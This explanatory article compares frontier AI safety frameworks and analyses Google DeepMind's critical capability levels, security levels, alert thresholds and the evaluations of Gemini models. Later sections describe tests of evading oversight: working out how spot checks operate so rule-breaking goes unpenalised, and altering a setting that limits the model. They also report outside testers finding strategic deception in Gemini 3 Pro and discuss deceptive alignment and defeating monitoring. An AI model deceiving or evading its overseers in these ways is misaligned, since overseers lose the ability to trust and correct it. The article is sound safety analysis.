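# Critical capability levels and how they compare with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and OpenAI's risk levels

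## What is a dangerous-capability threshold, and what does it trigger?

A dangerous-capability threshold is a written description of the level of ability at which an AI model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The usual example is helping a novice make a biological weapon, and most lists also include cyber attacks and the automation of AI research. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models set out these thresholds in published policies, or frameworks, on severe risk. They commit to having certain safeguards ready before they further develop or deploy a model that crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate critical capability levels for each kind of harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with AI Safety Levels, broad tiers loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in pathogen laboratories. OpenAI's Preparedness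 Framework began with four grades of risk, from low to critical, in each of four categories.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three companies to publish frontier AI safety policies. Anthropic published its policy on 18 September 2023 and OpenAI published a version marked "Beta" on 18 December 2023, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research institute. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Companies also revise their policies. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its own, the latest being 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

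### The if-then rule

The frameworks use different terms but make the same conditional promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before the developer takes step Z. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls this an "if-then commitment", a term it credits to another paper, and specifies that the developer delays Z for as long as Y is missing. Step Z may be public release, internal use or further training, and a single framework may treat these differently. OpenAI's first framework, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), barred the release of a model still rated "high" after safeguards but allowed its further development. It barred both for a model still rated "critical".

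People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can accept the same if-then commitment, because it requires safeguards only when such models appear. Someone who thinks they never will expects to pay for little beyond some tests. The commitment also gives a company something to plan towards, which matters because strong security takes years to build and the dangerous capability may come first. But this approach suits only catastrophes that are few, large and preventable. Where harm builds up through many small incidents, there is no obvious place to put a threshold, and the Carnegie Endowment concedes that noticing harms and reacting to them may work better.

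### Capability, risk and computing power

A threshold can be based on something other than a model's capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between capability, risk and compute thresholds. Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, risk thresholds on how likely and how large a harm is, and compute thresholds on the amount of computation used to train the model.

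Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained on more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. Compute is a very poor indicator of what the finished model can do, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

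Older industries set limits directly on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An equivalent limit for AI could, for example, cap how much releasing a model may raise the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon.

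Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. More compute has tended to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. But risk also depends on factors such as how many people want to do harm, what resources they have, and how well prepared society is. For example, tighter control over DNA synthesis would lower the risk from a given model without changing its capability.

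Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues say. Developers chose capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities but cannot yet reliably estimate its risk. Aircraft makers can count flight hours and failures, but there is no comparable record of attacks in which the attackers used a model for advice. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a set number also has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate.

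When thresholds are defined by capability rather than risk, those in different domains may carry quite different levels of risk without anyone noticing. A company that asks only whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, not how likely that is, may also set its threshold too low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then modeling the paths to harm to find the capability at which risk would exceed that amount, and then basing day-to-day decisions mainly on capability. This seems right, though the tolerable level of risk, which has to be set first, is the hardest number to find.

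OpenAI's first framework confusingly used the term "risk thresholds" for thresholds that described abilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that capability thresholds are the most common approach in these frameworks. It recommends that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion about the same model. Capability thresholds can reasonably be held to the same standard, but the companies freely use words like "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe", which leave a good deal to the evaluator's judgment.

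### A biological threat, from scenario to test

In an example from the Carnegie Endowment, someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no specialist training wants to release a weapon capable of mass casualties. The obstacle is a lack of expertise. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it this way. In the *threat scenario*, a model takes the place of an expert adviser and so removes a protection that nobody designed.

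Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. To help an attacker cause such harm, a model would have to advise interactively and work out why a step failed, perhaps from a photograph of the work in progress. Reciting a textbook would not be enough, since the attacker can already get the textbook.

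That description becomes a *threshold* once it specifies a level. The Carnegie Endowment sets the level at the point where the attacker would have a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. It does not define "catastrophically damaging" exactly, but gives the estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19 as one point of reference.

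The threshold depends on *uplift*, which is how much the model adds to what a person or group could do without it. In an experiment, uplift is the success rate of people who have the model minus that of a control group with the same time, money and equipment but no model. If 12 in 100 people succeeded with the model and 1 in 100 without it (the figures are invented), the uplift would be 11 percentage points. Both rates matter, because a high success rate isn't due to the model if the control group matches it, and a tenfold increase from one in a million still leaves a very small chance of success.

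The result also depends on which tools the control group can use. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI, in the biological threshold that METR quotes, compares against the tools available in 2021. It makes sense to hold the baseline fixed, because if each control group had last year's chatbot, every new model might show only a small uplift over its predecessor while the total uplift kept growing.

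Nobody can run the ideal test, because its participants would have to make and release a weapon. Evaluators can approximate it with laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless substitute for the pathogen. These tasks are informative but slow and expensive. Evaluators can also have a human expert stand in for the future model over a chat channel, to learn which steps advice helps with most, and then turn the transcripts into automated questions. The most common method in 2024 was to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

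The cheap tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is very probably far from the threshold, while one that passes may or may not be near it. For a while, developers could rely on models failing. In August 2024, METR wrote that language models gave no substantially better help towards a biological weapon than a search engine did. Its December 2025 edition drops that statement and cites OpenAI's finding that some of its models, before safeguards, were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Once models pass the cheap tests, developers need slow, expensive experiments to learn much more about how close they are to the threshold.

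Any of these tests can underestimate a model's capabilities if the evaluators prompt it poorly or withhold tools that a determined user would supply, so a serious evaluation tries to elicit the model's best performance. A test can also overestimate those capabilities if the answers were in the model's training data.

For these reasons, and because models improve between tests, developers act before a model reaches the threshold. The gap, or *margin*, has to cover whatever ability a model might gain before the next test. Google DeepMind calls its tests early warning evaluations and sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. When progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the alert threshold.

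### Safeguards, and who might steal the weights

A model at the threshold needs two kinds of protection. *Deployment safeguards* limit misuse by people who use the model through the developer's service. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, closing accounts, and verifying who the users are. *Security safeguards* protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Deployment safeguards do little without security safeguards, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusal training and run the model unmonitored. For the same reason, publishing the weights of a model above the threshold raises a separate and harder question. In the Carnegie Endowment's version of the commitment, a determined attacker must reliably fail to get the advice out of the deployed model, and a terrorist group must be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

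The frameworks borrow a scale from RAND that sets the security needed to protect model weights according to who might steal them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to military takeover, and sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes the classes in *Securing AI Model Weights* as ranging from opportunistic criminals after money to the best-resourced operations of nation-states. Each class can do everything that the weaker ones can. Security level 1 (SL1) is the security needed against the weakest class, and SL5 is the security needed against the strongest. The scale first includes a defensive measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it blocks. For example, eight of the 38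 methods are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes and feasible for one or both of the state-level ones.

The underlying scores describe a single operation, but repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

Google DeepMind recommends a level on this scale for each of its critical capability levels. It follows RAND's goals for each level but does not adopt RAND's lists of specific measures. The scale covers only model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a parallel scale for the know-how behind the models, which is harder to guard because some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation.

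### Residual risk and the decision

A model's *inherent risk* is the risk it poses before any safeguards, and its *residual risk* is what remains after them. Capability tests help measure inherent risk. To assess residual risk, the developer has to attack its own safeguards, usually through red teaming, in which a team acts as an adversary and tries to get the model to give forbidden help. Google DeepMind treats the inherent risk of a model below the threshold as acceptable and requires nothing more under its framework. If the model is above the threshold, someone has to show that the residual risk is acceptable.

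Google DeepMind requires a *safety case* once a model has reached a critical level. Safety cases come from industries where failure can kill people, and carmakers and hospitals now use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the biological example, the objective might be that releasing the model adds no more than a tolerable amount to the likelihood of an attack. The argument would be that a determined novice cannot get useful help from the model, and the evidence would be the red team's failed attempts to get such help. The scope would name the model version and the group of users, so a case made for a few vetted laboratories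 would not carry over to the general public. Writing this down lets outsiders find weaknesses in the argument.

The next step is the *decision* to proceed, to add safeguards and test again, or to wait, which remains a judgement. Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The public availability of comparable models with weaker safeguards counts in a model's favour, because the marginal risk, meaning the risk that one more such model adds, is then likely to be low. The people making the judgement work for the company that wants to release the model. Waiting is also the part of the promise most vulnerable to competition. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2024 that a voluntary commitment might contain an escape clause, allowing a developer to stop complying if a rival with no such commitment came close to building something more capable.

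## How does Google DeepMind define its critical capability levels?

Google DeepMind has five critical capability levels in force and, below them, two tracked capability levels for lesser harm. All seven come from version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026), which was still the latest version the company listed in July 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, assesses the company's newest model against levels of both kinds.

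The levels fall into four domains. Three cover misuse by people: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The fourth covers both machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning the use of AI to build better AI, and misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

### From a path to harm to a level

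To define a critical capability level, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then determines the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow one of them.

The procedure is easiest to follow for cyber attacks, because past attacks left a record. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years, including ransomware, state espionage and self-spreading worms. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance of the target to the attackers' actions once inside. With one or two experts per case, they estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Under this approach, an AI capability matters if it makes an expensive phase of an attack cheap.

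There is much less evidence for estimating harm from CBRN weapons. The researchers relied on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement. Google DeepMind calls the estimates highly uncertain, and uses them to rank scenarios and roughly gauge how much harm a model might add. For manipulation, the researchers counted only outcomes such as financial loss, psychological injury or damage to democracy. They excluded the loss of autonomy a person suffers when a model bypasses their reasoning.

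The ML R&D levels are based on four concerns. Malicious actors might find it easier to develop dangerous AI. Researchers might depend on an assistant that subtly subverts their work. Automated research might concentrate economic and political power. Progress might also move too fast for the institutions that oversee it. Google DeepMind set the levels where its research suggested, "in a holistic sense", a meaningful need for stronger safeguards, which is a considerably looser method than the one it used for cyber. It did not try to estimate how much a model adds to any of these risks, because they are abstract and have no history to learn from.

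Because the levels describe minimal capabilities, a model below all of them lacks something essential to every path to an attack that Google DeepMind has listed. Suppose one path requires abilities A and B, and another requires only C. A model with only A can complete neither path, so it stays below the level, while a model with C reaches it, whatever else it lacks. Google DeepMind therefore treats a model below every level as acceptable without further safeguards under the framework. This reasoning does not cover paths that nobody foresaw or that staff left out as minor. The company partly allows for this by continuing to look for new scenarios and domains.

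Google DeepMind's method should yield a set of abilities, but the published CBRN and cyber levels do not name any. They describe added harm and leave the abilities to the threat research and tests behind them, so an outsider cannot tell from the CBRN level what a model would have to be able to do to reach it.

### The levels in force

The table gives all seven levels in paraphrase. The security levels are those of RAND's scale, apart from 2+, which is Google DeepMind's own.

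| Level | A model reaches it when it | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | helps actors with low to medium resources enough, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ | Some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, so stolen weights could do great damage. The actors who would gain most are unlikely to be very capable thieves. |
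| Cyber uplift 1 | helps with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model. Automated defence and social adaptation probably make costlier security unwarranted. |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in chosen high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society has ways to defend itself. |
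| ML R&D acceleration 1 | has sped up AI development so that progress runs substantially faster than historical rates | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. The weights alone are worth less than the whole system around them. |
| ML R&D automation 1 | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond the other levels. |
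| CBRN uplift (tracked) | helps the same actors enough to create a material risk of attacks whose harm is significant but not severe | None stated | None stated |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | can use details of its own deployment and get round basic oversight, so that nobody can rule out its significantly undermining human control | None stated | None stated |

Each number is the minimum security level that Google DeepMind recommends the whole industry apply to a model at that capability level. Google DeepMind says its own security may often be higher, and that the recommendations will work only if every frontier developer follows them. It stresses the need for shared adoption most for automation, where it accepts that level 4 security may substantially slow innovation.

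*Security Level 2+* adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. The company defines the level by this aim rather than by a fixed list of measures, but says it "may include" dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks on staff with sensitive access, a search of the training data for signs of tampering, exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups, and 24-hour incident response.

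Until April 2026, Google DeepMind set the security level for the three misuse levels at SL2. It then raised this to SL2+ but kept its reasons almost word for word, and for CBRN they no longer fit well. It argues against stronger security because the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to pose a threat on the scale of RAND's third class of attacker, which covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. But SL2+ adds protection against roughly that class, namely insiders and well-resourced criminals.

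The old argument was weak anyway, because whoever steals the weights may not be the one who builds the weapon. A criminal group could steal the weights and publish them, giving a poorly funded attacker free access. The higher number is therefore easier to defend than the explanation given with it. In the cyber domain, the company concedes that well-resourced states might want the model, but it still chooses a level aimed at non-state attackers. It is counting on defenders to use AI as well and on society to adapt in time.

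A model reaches acceleration level 1 once people *have used* it to speed up AI development. By then they must have been running it for some time, under whatever security it had, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold. The definition also compares progress with "historical rates" without specifying the years or how to measure progress. If the baseline moves forward with time, a steady acceleration could come to look normal.

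Automation level 1 is the most concrete of the seven because it specifies both a point of comparison (a Google research team) and a limit on cost. A system that did everything such a team does at ten times the cost would not count. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, but "every team" fits better with the reason for the security level, which concerns very rapid progress to much stronger systems.

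The tracked levels also require safeguards, in proportion to their lower risk. Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but it does not require a safety case or recommend a numbered security level. For the stealth level, it can also accept a model without further safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Misuse levels have no such exception because the dangerous intentions would be the user's.

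### One definition, phrase by phrase

CBRN uplift level 1 is a single sentence of eighteen words, and most of them need interpretation.

Google DeepMind does not give a budget, team size or length of time for "low to medium resourced actors." The phrase excludes states and the richest groups, presumably because they could build such weapons without a model's advice. It does not specify skill, so it covers both a trained biologist with little money and a complete novice, who may get very different amounts of help. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users, but gave minimal and sometimes negative help to people with less training.

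Google DeepMind gives its baseline for "uplift", a world without generative AI, only in a footnote. In practice, its red teams compare what the model tells them at each stage of a scenario with what a person could find on the internet. The company considers rival models only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can therefore reach a critical capability level when compared with the internet and still be released partly because of how it compares with rival models.

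The "reference scenarios" are the particular attacks that the company's researchers have chosen to analyse. The framework does not list them, because a detailed list would help attackers. But whether a model reaches the level depends on which scenarios are chosen. If staff add a scenario, a model that was below the level may move above it without any change to the model. A model that gives dangerous help only outside the chosen scenarios stays below the level.

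*"Additional expected harm."* "Expected" has its mathematical sense here, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. For one scenario, a simple version of the sum is

additional expected harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without generative AI) × harm per success

and the total is the sum over all scenarios. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 50,000 people, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. The additional expected harm is 20 × 0.0005 × 50,000, or 500 deaths a year. If 40 groups tried, it would be 1,000. The same model could therefore be below the level in a quiet year and above it in a worse one. Although Google DeepMind calls this a capability threshold, it has taken on much of the character of a risk threshold.

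"At severe scale" could describe either the total expected harm or the event itself. On the first reading, the 500 expected deaths must themselves amount to severe harm. On the second, the event must be severe, as 50,000 deaths surely are, and the model must make it more likely, here by about one percentage point a year. The same model could therefore meet this condition on one reading but not the other. Google DeepMind does not say how many deaths or how much financial damage would be severe, and the glossary it added in April 2026 does not define "severe".

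The definition of the CBRN critical capability level is also nearly circular. Any critical capability level is one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The CBRN definition adds the kind of weapon, the kind of actor and the baseline, but otherwise repeats that a model reaches the level by adding severe harm. The tracked CBRN level has the same actors, scenarios and baseline, so the boundary between the two levels depends almost entirely on the difference between "significant" and "severe".

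### How the levels changed

Google DeepMind has revised the levels three times in under two years. The first version, from May 2024, had seven. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists their domains as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D. Autonomy, which is something a model can do rather than a kind of harm, no longer has its own domain. The company now evaluates agency across domains as a general ability, along with tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. The biosecurity domain now also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. These changes suggest that the first list mixed causes of harm with kinds of harm and defined biosecurity too narrowly.

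Version 2.0, from February 2025, recommended a security level for each critical level. Before that, reaching a critical level did not by itself tell the company how well to guard the model's weights. Version 2.0 also addressed deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model hides aims of its own while appearing to cooperate, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records. The company wrote exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to work out how to achieve its aims, for instance by avoiding its overseers. These levels cover harm that a model causes on its own account, which levels based only on what people do with a model would have missed.

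The September 2025 revision, version 3.0, changed the wording most. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the manipulation level in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* and said that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The revision also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models at the advanced ML R&D levels. The reviews had previously covered only external releases, although a model that automates AI research may do most of its damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

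"Sharpened" implies that the earlier definitions were too broad, and one case supports that. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which predates the revision, had reached the CBRN level, but later analysis persuaded the company that it had not. Under version 3.0, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind explained that the new approach focuses more directly on added real-world harm and less on capability in isolation.

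A less charitable reading is that the company changed the threshold once a model had come close to it. We can't tell from the published text which reading is right, because it does not quantify the severity that the new definition requires. The company's own later finding that Deep Think had stayed below the old level somewhat supports the charitable reading. Still, a developer that redefines a threshold just as its models approach it ought to publish how the same model measures against both the old and new definitions.

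When Google DeepMind raised the threshold for critical capability levels to severe harm, models that could help with smaller attacks fell below it. Version 3.0 required nothing further for these models, although the company said it applied safeguards before models reached that level. The tracked levels filled part of this gap in April 2026. In a note added to the earlier announcement, Flynn and colleagues say these levels are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner. There is no tracked level for cyber attacks or manipulation, even though Gemini models had met the alert threshold for cyber attacks well before the revision. Google DeepMind says only that it may add more tracked levels as its research develops.

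The framework's treatment of misalignment changed more than the announcement suggests. The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness matches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 from version 3.0 almost word for word. Version 3.0 listed it as a critical level, but only as an illustration, and gave no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It is now a lower kind of level but has an actual process, including periodic assessments that cover risky uses inside the company.

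The company's threat research gives some support for the move down. The company concluded that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The tracked level requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight. Even so, "significantly undermining human control" is a strange way to describe harm that is by definition not severe.

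The framework no longer includes Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which described a model whose overseers could not detect or rule out such behaviour even while monitoring its outputs, including its written reasoning. In 2025 the company had no safeguard for that level beyond further research. Version 3.1 has no level specifically for a model that defeats monitoring. The ML R&D levels may cover one indirectly if the ability to deceive develops alongside the ability to do advanced research, but the two won't necessarily develop together.

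### Vague terms and weak commitments

The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged version 3.1 of the framework an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and Security Level 2+. It also found the new governance section thin and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The governance section is a single short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the body that decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. Elsewhere, the framework calls this body only "the appropriate governance function".

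The reliance on internal judgement is more serious because the definitions are vague. Separate teams of evaluators might well agree on whether a model had reached automation level 1, but for the CBRN level they could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the added harm was severe. The April 2026 glossary defines many terms, such as inherent risk assessment and high-risk internal deployment, but not "uplift", "reference scenarios", "significant" or "severe".

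Google DeepMind could give an order of magnitude for "severe" harm, even though it cannot safely publish detailed attack scenarios and a precise figure would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Saying that "severe" begins at, for instance, a thousand deaths would not help anyone plan an attack, and would leave room for uncertainty about whether a model reaches that threshold. The company could also state, without any risk, which years its "historical rates" of AI progress cover.

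Some of the commitments attached to the levels are weak. Google DeepMind can give a model less than the recommended security if it judges the protection adequate, for example because the protection matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all stay below the recommended level and cite each other as justification. The recommended level also does not apply if Google DeepMind decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

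Small edits between versions 3.0 and 3.1 strengthen some commitments and weaken others. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions for accepting a model at a critical level with "if, for example", so a company official could have accepted one on other grounds. Version 3.1 uses only "if", which makes the conditions firmer. But the company promised in version 3.0 to *update* the framework at least once a year, and in version 3.1 it promises to *review* it. In 2025, the company also said it believed its process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk. It has since dropped "reliably", perhaps just to be honest about what the process can do.

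The blogger thezvi argues in *Gemini 4 Argon* that safety decisions increasingly depend on trusting the developer, because developers run many tests and then make a holistic judgement. He thinks this works in a company that has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, but fails completely in one that only pretends to. He finds the three major companies' decisions reasonable so far, but says that none of them will commit to anything. The wording of the critical levels now affects Google DeepMind's decisions. In October 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the levels for CBRN and cyber attacks, both of which depend on an undefined "severe scale".

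## How does Google DeepMind decide that a model has reached a level, and what follows?

The levels are loosely worded, so a lot depends on how Google DeepMind compares a model with them. Under version 3.1 of its framework, staff test a new model, check the results against an alert threshold, look more closely at any model that crosses it, and decide whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. Four Gemini models crossed at least one alert threshold between 2025 and February 2026. The company says none of them had reached a critical capability level.

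### When a model needs a full assessment

Google DeepMind commits to a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of each new frontier model. Versions that stem mainly from the same foundational training run count as one model. The company repeats the assessment for a later version only if it is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Staff usually check for such a gain after a round of post-training, when developers refine a model that has finished its main training. They look at the model's size, origin, input types and scores on general benchmarks, and may rerun some of the automated tests for dangerous capabilities.

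Google DeepMind therefore releases many models based on another model's test results. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the tests of Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 3 Flash is less capable. (A model card is a short document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.) Similarly, its *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers back to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers back to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had reached no tracked or critical level under the April 2026 framework.

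Full assessments include slow expert work, so it makes sense to save them for models whose results might differ from earlier ones. The weak point is relying on general benchmarks to spot such models. For example, a developer could train a model further on hacking and raise its ability there while its general scores barely moved.

Google DeepMind can also skip the full assessment for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers would accept the risk even if the model had reached a level. Internal use does not by itself trigger an assessment. The company promises to run its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, but the only fixed deadline is the first external release. This deadline is better suited to misuse than to automated AI research, which starts inside the company.

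### What the tests measure

Early warning evaluations test whether a model has the abilities needed for a particular path to harm. Staff give the model tools, supporting software and extra computing time. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the tests in each domain.

To test a model's skill at cyber attacks, the company and an outside partner wrote 50 challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Twelve are hard, at the level of an experienced professional, and each isolates one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved both in the intended way.

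A model passes a challenge if any one of its attempts succeeds, and staff allow between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about an 18% chance of passing in 10 attempts (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>) and about a 98% chance in 200. Counting any success as a pass is sensible for an early warning because it errs towards caution. But a score of 11 out of 12 does not mean that the model reliably does professional work, and some of the gap between two models could come from the number of attempts each had.

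The score put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. The company then examined the model more closely with 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks, in which a model might have to find a weakness, break in, map the network and then break in again. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and the company concluded that it was still below the critical level. The result, which the company called preliminary, is reassuring, but the test requires more of a model than the level does. Cyber uplift level 1 concerns help to attackers, and Google DeepMind itself regards partial automation as a way to cut their costs, yet a model that completed four stages of a five-stage attack and left the last one to a person would score zero.

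The manipulation test was an experiment on 610 people in Britain, recruited through an online research platform. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Researchers compared how much the two groups' opinions changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. On most measures, the Gemini models had significantly more effect than the flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but researchers found no significant difference between the two models' effects on people, and the results were not near the alert threshold.

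Google DeepMind lists the lack of uplift over earlier models among its key findings. But the critical level compares a model with a world without generative AI, so the relevant comparison is between the chatbot and the flashcards. A single conversation with a volunteer is also weak evidence of how prolonged contact with a persuasive model could affect someone facing a serious decision.

To test for AI research ability, the company used RE-Bench, a public benchmark of seven small machine learning projects that each take a person several hours. It left out the two that need internet access. Gemini 3 Pro had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and on most tasks only the best attempt counted. It roughly doubled the scores of the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks, but its overall score was substantially below the alert threshold. The company applied this result to the acceleration level too, reasoning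 that a model with low scores on such a narrow set of tasks was unlikely to be speeding up AI progress.

That reasoning gets weaker as scores rise, since a model could do well on short projects without making a laboratory much faster. Version 3.1 allows Google DeepMind to use better evidence, from its own experience of using AI to speed up its research. The other tests have to be conservative because outsiders might work much harder than the company's testers to get dangerous help from a model. But the company does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself.

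The last group of tests measured the model's ability to evade oversight. In one, the model works as a customer support agent and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, but occasional checks penalise violations, so a model scores best by working out how the checks operate. In another, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and it can finish the task only by finding and changing that setting. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

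Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that a model with so little stealth and situational awareness was very unlikely to cause severe harm this way. This is a fair answer for Gemini 3 Pro, but it will apply to later models only if they also score low on stealth and situational awareness.

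### What happens after an alert

Google DeepMind sets each alert threshold "marginally earlier" than the critical level, and the gap has to cover any progress between two full assessments. To use invented figures, if models gained 5 points a month on some scale and the company tested every four months, the alert threshold would have to be at least 20 points below the critical level. If models improved twice as fast, the company would need a gap of 40 points or a test every two months.

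When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, with help from outside experts where needed. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, the company says it includes a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests and threat scenarios. If it can't rule out that a model has reached the level, it labels the model accordingly and applies matching safeguards.

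The company then draws up a response plan, which in most cases centres on safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level, the company may revise the alert threshold instead. This makes sense if, for example, most new models solve the twelve hard cyber challenges, because passing them then no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. But the rule also lets a company change a threshold that its model has just crossed. It fits awkwardly with the definition of the threshold, which is supposed to be just below the critical level. A model that crosses it should not be distant from that level, so by revising the threshold Google DeepMind in effect admits that it was in the wrong place.

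Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off the cyber alert. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's ratings of AI companies, records that the model set off the alert for cyber uplift but reached neither of the cyber levels then in force, which covered uplift and autonomy. According to Google DeepMind's text in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and also set off the alert, but did not reach the critical level. The company said it would continue to apply safeguards.

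| Model | Cyber | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Alert; below the critical level | CBRN alert not yet reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Alert; below the critical level | CBRN alert; the company could not at first rule out the critical level, but later did |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Alert; below the critical level | No alert for CBRN, manipulation or ML R&D |
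| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Alert; below the critical level | No new alerts |
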